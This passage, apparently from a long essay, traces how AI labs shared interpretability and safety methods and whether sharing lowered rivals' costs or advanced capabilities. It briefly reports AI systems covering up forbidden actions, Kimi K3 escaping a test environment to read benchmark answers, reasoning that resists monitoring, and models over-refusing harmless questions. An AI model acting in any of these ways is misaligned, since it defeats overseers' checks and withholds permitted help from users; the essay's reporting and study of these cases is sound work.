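If a model does store its features in superposition, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. It takes the activity *x* at one point in the model, computes a strength *f*ᵢ for every feature in the set, and rebuilds the activity from those strengths as *x̂*. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

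‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total strength of the features, which are never negative. If λ is 0.1, a description that uses three features with a total strength of 3 and leaves an error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.5. One that uses ten features with a total strength of 6 and halves the error to 0.1 has a loss of 0.7. Training favors the three-feature description, which is also easier for a person to read.

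Academic and independent researchers reached this method at about the same time as Anthropic. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had tried it on artificial data in late 2022. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of open models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and found features that were easier to interpret than those from other methods. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed about three weeks later. It studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script. A rater scored samples of neurons and features for interpretability out of 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

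Anthropic let readers browse the features but did not release the model. Later that month, Nanda trained sparse autoencoders on his own one-layer model and released the weights and code. The Pythia paper's first author, Hoagy Cunningham, later joined Anthropic.

The larger labs then scaled the method up:

| Work | Model studied | Features | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, one middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million in three autoencoders | A website for browsing features |
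| OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | Code, a feature viewer, and autoencoders for GPT-2 |
| Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope*, August 2024 | Gemma 2, in three sizes | Over 30 million across more than 400 autoencoders | All the autoencoders, for a model with open weights |

Anthropic's features were often abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code, to flattery and to deception. About 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features never activated on the sample of text the researchers checked.

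OpenAI's team, led by Leo Gao, dealt with part of that problem. Their autoencoder kept only the *k* strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, so the training loss didn't need a penalty on feature strength. With that and a few other changes, only 7 per cent of the 16 million features were dead. To measure how much the autoencoder missed, they replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

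DeepMind worked on a different flaw, which is that penalizing a feature's strength makes the autoencoder underestimate it. If a feature's true strength is 1, the loss (1 − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.1 the autoencoder outputs 0.95. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated detecting which features are active from estimating their strength, and penalized only the detection. Their version needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. JumpReLU, a later DeepMind design used in Gemma Scope, gives each feature its own threshold and ignores any activity below it.

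The labs borrowed from each other throughout. Google DeepMind modeled its informal progress reports, which included replications and failures, on Anthropic's monthly updates. Anthropic used DeepMind's JumpReLU in its 2025 work. Other groups have used OpenAI's rule of keeping the *k* strongest features, and its fast code for doing so.

Outsiders could test some of these results much more thoroughly than others. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could read the examples Anthropic chose to show and, for a short time, chat with a version fixated on the bridge. They could not train a competing autoencoder on the same activity or look for features Anthropic had missed. The same was true of GPT-4. With Gemma 2 they could do both, and DeepMind had already done the most demanding computation. Training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activity filled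 about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 20,000 one-terabyte hard drives.

### Publishing what failed

In March 2025, DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into the method, and reasoned that if it would later be useful for hard problems, it should already help with an easier one. They tested it on detecting harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safeguards.

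The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples which direction in the model's activity is associated with harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 examples, then tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected the autoencoder's features to work better on the unfamiliar examples, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

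The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe using the rebuilt activity instead of the original also did worse, so the autoencoder was losing information relevant to the task.

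The autoencoders did help in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before running the comparison, which helped the probe too.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this failure on one task would not have changed their plans by itself, but others had found much the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the method where data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the training data, and could not get a consistent improvement over simple baselines. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both studies. DeepMind made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

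DeepMind could have kept this quiet, but it published the experimental design and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models that takes little compute. The model and the original autoencoders were open, so others could repeat most of the work, although the test set included some internal Google chat data. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure success.

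Anthropic continued to work on sparse autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool and presented a variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation. The two labs' positions may be compatible, because DeepMind had tested whether the features help to detect something a researcher already has in mind, and had recommended keeping them for exploring unexplained behavior.

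### Circuit tracing and its replication

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, published a method for tracing these links in the same month as DeepMind's negative results. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activity at one layer and uses a few features to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will contribute. They then replaced the neurons with the transcoder so they could calculate how much each active feature added to other features and to the answer. They drew the result as an attribution graph, a map of the steps behind one response.

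In a companion paper, they applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's current models. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the transcoder only approximates the model, the graph might not have reflected how Haiku itself worked. To check, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Haiku with California features, and it answered "Sacramento".

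The companion paper contains ten such case studies, including one in which Haiku picked a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. All ten were successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat any of this on Haiku. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models, which do not include Claude. Members of Anthropic's Fellows program, which funds outside researchers, built it with Decode Research, the group behind the interpretability website Neuronpedia. The software first supported a Gemma model from Google and a Llama model from Meta, and later added one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

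In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and the interpretability startup Goodfire published a joint review of the method. By then users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. They could also alter features there and watch the effect on the model (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced the review. Two of them had worked on this research at rival labs since its early days. McGrath, who had commented on *Zoom In* as a DeepMind researcher, was now at Goodfire.

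The review reported that replications had reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. Since Lindsey and Ameisen had helped invent the method, the more independent evidence came from groups that wrote their own software. EleutherAI built a separate library, and Goodfire tried the method on GPT-2. Researchers had already worked out by other means how GPT-2 handles "greater than", for example when choosing a plausible end date for a war. Goodfire found sensible structure, but possibly not the same breakdown of the computation as the earlier research.

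The mechanisms people found in small open models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, which leaves some uncertainty about the most striking claims. Planning a rhyme may require a more capable model than outsiders could trace in 2025. If so, the failure to find something equally impressive in a small model is little evidence for or against the claims about Haiku.

The open models let researchers examine the method's faults closely. Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead showed a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. The transcoder can give the right outputs while breaking up the structure that produced them. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds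 in general. In many graphs, too much of the computation fell into the part that the transcoder had failed to capture, so researchers couldn't trace it.

Lindsey and colleagues also reported engineering results that a company might have kept to itself. Cross-layer transcoders outperformed simpler single-layer ones, but not dramatically. Adding a shortcut connection to the single-layer transcoders, which had looked like a less demanding alternative, didn't clearly help. Tuning a transcoder to match the model's final output made the graphs slightly worse. Such work takes a lot of storage even when a model's weights are open. Saving the activity of every layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, over a billion tokens of text, takes more than 130 terabytes. The group released several trained transcoders so that others would not have to start from scratch.

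### Neurons again, and Anthropic's priorities in 2026

The case for sparse autoencoders started from the belief that single neurons are too tangled to read. In 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people responsible for that belief, said it was largely a mistake. He had co-written *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now worked at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he went back to the car detector whose signal seemed to be stored among dog neurons. If the network had been storing the signal there, some later neuron should have read it out, but he found none that did.

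One neuron responded to both cats and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues specifically denied that the two had anything in common. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements from later networks, keeping its size and training data the same. He and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new one easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on the threshold for "one job" and on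 how much weak activity is counted.

Other researchers have since tested parts of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported that neurons in language models have short descriptions that help to predict when they will activate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, working partly on Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, but adds the word "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

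Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Sparse autoencoders would then still have a use, since many of them, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, are applied to the residual stream rather than the neurons.

Skeptics think Cammarata has promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Even with a short description of every neuron, researchers would still have the harder job of explaining how millions of them act together. But because the models are public, outsiders can help settle the dispute, and Cammarata could overturn his own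 2020 result without asking OpenAI for anything. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

Anthropic has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now does some basic science but concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

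One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing internally when they did so.

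This work is harder to share in a form that others can check, because investigating what Claude did in a particular incident requires Claude's internal activity, which only Anthropic has. Rival labs can read the conclusions and try the technique on their own models, but academics can try it only on open models.

Anthropic has continued to release interpretability tools. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique Anthropic had introduced earlier that year for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version incorporated an improvement from another published variant and more reliably picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They released the code and the lenses, with a demonstration on an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

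## Whether sharing lowered rivals' cost of precaution

The cost of precaution consists of inventing a safety method, running it, and accepting lost performance and delay. Publishing a method spares rivals most of the cost of inventing it. It reduces the rest only if the method is cheaper to run, faster or less damaging to performance than what they would have used instead.

Publication also saves a rival nothing until the rival uses the method. A lab's technical reports can show that it adopted a method a competitor had shared, but they seldom show that the sharing made the difference. The lab might otherwise have developed something similar or bought it elsewhere.

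### The performance cost at different model sizes

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax on seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The precaution was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Each model took the same tests with and without the prompt. Four months later, Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison for RLHF.

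| Precaution | Test | Smaller models | Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writing short Python programs | Worse | Better |
| Prompt | Predicting the last word of a passage | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| RLHF | Average of seven language tests, with no worked examples | Worse | Better |
| RLHF, on models already trained on code | Writing short Python programs | Worse | Better |

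RLHF reduced performance in models below about 10 billion parameters and improved it in larger ones. Bai and colleagues concluded that studying only small models could mislead researchers about how alignment affects performance.

The gains were modest and may not reflect new knowledge. Given a few worked examples before each question, the large models did about as well without RLHF as with it. On the programming test, a large model with a few examples in its prompt slightly outperformed the one trained with RLHF. The training probably taught the models mainly to recognize what kind of answer a question required, which examples can also do.

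Model size may not be the whole explanation either. Bai and colleagues noted that their raters had talked mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models better. OpenAI's InstructGPT was built on a model more than three times as large, yet training still lowered its scores on several standard tests until OpenAI changed the training method.

These averages also combine helpfulness, which sells a product, with harmlessness, which is closer to a precaution. People judging only helpfulness preferred an assistant trained only to be helpful over one also trained to be harmless. The conflict between the two aims was weaker in larger reward models. When Anthropic gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the 13-million-parameter model and 1.5 per cent in the largest.

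Bai and colleagues blamed part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on their own data. In conversations about harmful requests, raters had picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but saw few good examples of how to decline. By reporting this, Anthropic gave other labs a chance to collect better data from the start.

### What later research found about the alignment tax

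Since 2025, much of the research on the alignment tax has been about reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. For these models, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as any drop in reasoning score after safety training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that improved safety more also reduced the model's general ability more. Other researchers have reduced such losses without eliminating them. The survey defines this loss as something that safety training "inevitably" causes, but Anthropic's larger models are a counterexample. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), results depend on how researchers train and test the model, so researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than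 assume a loss.

A model can also become less useful by refusing too much. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked 26 models questions about 16 countries. The models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In some cases a model refused a question even though its internal probabilities matched survey respondents' answers.

Larger models did not have a smaller tax by this measure. Across 17 models, the correlation between size and extra refusals was weak and not statistically significant (0.169, *p* = 0.517). In two families of open models, extra refusals rose with each further stage of training. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can keep its score on a programming test while refusing more questions about politics. But they suggest that a lab can't rely on size alone to keep the tax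 low.

Using another lab's safety data also has a drawback for reasoning models. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), safety examples written by people or by a different model give a worse balance between safety and reasoning than examples revised to resemble the model's own output. A rival that downloads a dataset therefore saves the expense of making one but may lose more performance. It might do better to copy the other lab's method and have its own model generate the examples.

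### Anthropic's data and methods at Meta

Bai and colleagues released comparisons from their helpfulness conversations in 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness data later. They argued that labs should share alignment data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. They feared that AI as a whole could become less safe if alignment data became a commercial advantage. They had used OpenAI's published summarization data and regretted that releasing data was not standard practice. User privacy was one excuse for secrecy, since a company can't easily publish a dataset built from its customers' conversations.

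They also wrote that nobody could argue that alignment data would be used for harm, but a page later they warned that someone who can train a harmless model can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

Meta used Anthropic's data to help train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta started with public datasets, including Anthropic's, while it was still collecting its own, and kept them because it found no sign that they did harm. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons along with its own.

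Meta's use of Anthropic's comparisons is unusually direct evidence that sharing lowered a rival's costs. Because Anthropic had released them, Meta could begin before its own data was ready. But the saving was limited, because Meta still collected more than a million comparisons, many times what Anthropic had released, and so paid for most of the human work itself.

Meta also adopted a method from Anthropic's 2021 paper. The 4,600-word prompt had a practical disadvantage, because it filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once, and the model had to process it again for every request. Askell and colleagues solved this with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*θ is the model in training, they minimized

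*D*ₖₗ(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*θ(*X*))

This measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt differ from the original model's predictions with it. For example, if the prompt raises the probability of a polite refusal from 20 to 70 per cent, training moves the new model towards 70 per cent without the prompt. The lab trains the model once and then saves computing power on every request.

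Touvron and colleagues had Llama 2 answer risky requests with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. They found that this could make good answers vaguer, so they kept a new answer only when their safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Meta got the basic idea from Anthropic's paper but still had to find and fix this problem.

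### Constitutional AI at Google and DeepSeek

Constitutional AI replaces human judgments about harm with a short list of principles, the constitution. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human ones in RLHF.

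*Constitutional AI* gives several reasons why Anthropic developed the method. One was to have assistants explain their objections to harmful requests instead of being evasive. Another was speed, because a lab that changes its principles doesn't need to collect new human judgments. A rival that adopts the method can therefore save time and running costs as well as research costs.

At least two of Anthropic's rivals have reported drawing on constitutional AI. Google's first technical report on its Gemini models, in 2023, described a way of generating safety data that was "loosely inspired" by the method. Google used wording from its own content policies as the principles, and a language model revised answers and chose between candidates. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model said the company used constitutional AI in areas where it could not check answers automatically, and had V3 itself vote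 on the answers. DeepSeek credited the method with better results in subjective evaluations, so the company was not using it for safety alone.

Google and DeepSeek both credited Anthropic's work, which makes it less likely that they developed the method independently, but it's hard to know what they would have done without it. DeepMind, for example, had already written rules for its assistant Sparrow before Anthropic published constitutional AI, and might soon have replaced the human raters with a model. Google and DeepSeek supplied their own principles and computing power, so Anthropic's paper mostly saved them the work of designing and testing the procedure.

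### Shared tests and safety filters

A safety test can take longer to build than to run, so sharing one could reduce delay. In May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, free software for testing models. An Inspect test consists of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a way of scoring the results. Researchers can run the same test on many companies' models without rebuilding it. A public collection of Inspect tests includes versions of some that DeepMind developed to test for dangerous capabilities.

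Anthropic built Petri, which it released in October 2025, on top of Inspect. In Petri, one model plays a user and simulates the tools and surroundings that the tested model sees. Another model reads the conversations and scores them for behavior such as deception. A researcher only has to describe the situation to explore. For the release, Anthropic tried 111 such descriptions on 14 models, including several from its competitors.

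Inspect is a clear case of a lab adopting a shared tool, but it came from a British government institute, which doesn't compete with AI labs. The institute also used an early version of Petri to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would be better evidence of lower costs for rivals if a competitor used Petri on its own models. Anthropic's tests of other companies' models don't count, because those companies may not have changed their own testing.

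Even with a shared tool, a lab has to test every new model, read the worrying conversations and decide what to fix. If the tests reveal a serious problem, the lab may release the model later than it would have without them. Better tools could therefore lengthen delays at a lab that used to test very little.

Meta and OpenAI have also released classifiers, models that check whether a request or an answer breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, checks both against a list of harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, applies whatever policy the developer supplies, so a company can change its rules without retraining the classifier.

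Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips, trained an early version of its own safety classifier from Meta's Llama Guard. It added new examples and its own list of harms, but did not have to start from a general language model. Nvidia could have built a classifier from another open model, so Meta's release of the weights probably saved it some work without determining whether it would have a safety filter. A company that uses any of these classifiers must still pay to run a second model alongside its main one.

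### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyberattack data

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot took the unusual precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from part of the model's training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the process in detail. As Moonshot extended the later stages of training, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

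Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores from Moonshot:

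| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The precaution reduced the new model's improvement over K3 by 9.5 percentage points, only about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained. The rest of the improvement presumably came from skills that also make the model a good programmer, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

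The effect on legitimate work is less clear. K3.1 Pro remained competitive without the data, scoring 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Maier describes a comparison with and without the data only for the hacking test. Security teams may also have lost something useful, since Moonshot itself argued that open models help organizations inspect their own software, especially old systems that receive little attention.

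Research on removing dangerous material from training data had been published more than a year earlier. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, the British AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. They released the models, which varied in how strictly the data was filtered and at which stages of training, so other developers could compare the options. Filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted extensive attempts to train the missing knowledge back into them. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

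That resistance is especially valuable for an open model, since anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had also described filtering out material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Maier's account does not connect Moonshot's decision to any of this research. *Deep Ignorance* concerned biology and included filtering from the start of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so removing data later could not undo what the base had already learned. Moonshot may have adapted the published research, or it may have thought of the idea independently, because leaving out hacking data is an obvious response to finding that such data teaches a model to hack. The case shows that Moonshot adopted a kind of precaution that others had published, but not that it did so because they had published it.

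Moonshot had other reasons to act. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It was also under scrutiny. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

The Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools in the week before the announcement, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The proposal probably came too late to prompt changes to the training, although the company may have known the rules were coming.

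### Differences that remain between labs

Labs' safety practices still differ widely after years of publication, which suggests that the cost of inventing methods was not the main obstacle to precaution. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

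These grades are an imperfect measure of whether labs have adopted each other's methods. They also cover areas such as governance and disclosure, so a lab that uses a published method without saying so gets little credit. Meta received a poor grade even though it had used Anthropic's data and released its own widely available classifier.

Bengio and colleagues similarly found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies' plans for managing serious risks differ in the risks they cover and in how they define when a company must act. Any company can read another's plan for free, but following a strict one may mean delaying a profitable model.

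In government tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing an attack. NIST, the American standards agency, compared it with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for such work, which scored 24 per cent, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 was still well behind the strongest models. It never ran its own code in 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

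The testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which are on for public users. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Moonshot later removed training data in response to the same kind of risk, but K3.1 Pro could still solve most of the tasks in the company's own hacking test.

Some of this difference comes from how companies release their models. Anthropic or OpenAI can put a classifier between the customer and the model and keep it there. Moonshot could use Llama Guard in its own app, but anyone who downloads Kimi's weights can run the model without it. Published classifiers therefore lower the cost of precaution much more for a company that keeps its weights private.

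Engineering work is another obstacle. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both implementation difficulty and lost capability as drawbacks of a method, and predicts that labs will more readily adopt methods with little of either. The method it proposes adds artificially written documents to a model's ordinary training data. It needs no new algorithm or change to the model's design, and had only a slight effect on general capabilities.

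## Whether shared safety research advanced capabilities

Published safety research leaked capabilities only if it made rivals' systems more capable, rivals used it, and they were unlikely to find the same thing soon by themselves. If a competitor would have invented a method six months later, publishing it saved that competitor at most six months.

Safety research can also speed up AI development even if it is never published. A lab can use its own research to build a better product, whose success draws money and competitors into the field. Much of the criticism of RLHF is about this effect, not about publication.

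### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, but mostly to developers. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. RLHF had made OpenAI's models better at following instructions and less likely to embarrass the company, so critics concluded that a safety method had removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots.

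Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on the method, defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had a basic solution working. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Few were interested in how the approach might fail, because nobody had shown it could succeed.

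Christiano thought the effect on capabilities was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF did not yet make much difference to what companies earned, and that others would have developed it for commercial reasons as it became more valuable. He also saw a downside to holding it back, because people would underestimate what models could do and progress would later come more abruptly.

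He gave some estimates, which he called wild guesses. His work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent.

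They still disagreed about the result, which neither could measure. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and partly because Google and Microsoft had begun to race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

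Their main disagreement was about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to its free, simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. One possible test is to compare text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI sold before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and the second with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the difference was real but modest. However, OpenAI may have trained the two on different data, and one commenter who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better.

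Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was released in February 2023 and became notorious for its hostility to some users. Habryka considered it commercially unviable and took it as evidence of what happens without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, which were made without RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

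Another suggestion was that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot mainly by how bad its worst answers are. If so, RLHF was commercially valuable because it made models safer, and no lab could have shared the safety benefit without also sharing the commercial one.

One commenter also objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had not helped safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This is a fair answer if the early start helped safety researchers more than companies, and RLHF did have little commercial value when he began. But he conceded that most of the safety research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected some of it to work on much smaller models and was off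 by a factor of about 100, so safety researchers might have lost little by waiting.

Publication played a limited part in this. OpenAI built ChatGPT with its own method and could have done so without publishing any papers. Habryka argued that Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had helped invent RLHF and had already used it to train Sparrow, so Google did not need OpenAI's later papers to learn that it worked. Companies that had not taken part in the research, such as Meta, probably gained more from the published papers and data, but they joined a race that ChatGPT had already started.

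Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that some had helped to train large language models in the first place.

### What reasoning models owe to RLHF

The training of reasoning models looks much like RLHF, since it also uses reinforcement learning on scored answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. If an answer earns reward *r*, its advantage is

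(*r* − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

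Work on RLHF had shown that reinforcement learning could change a large language model's behavior without destroying its fluency. DeepSeek also penalized its model for moving too far from a reference model, as OpenAI had in 2019. By then many labs had software for generating answers, scoring them and updating a model, along with staff who knew how such training goes wrong.

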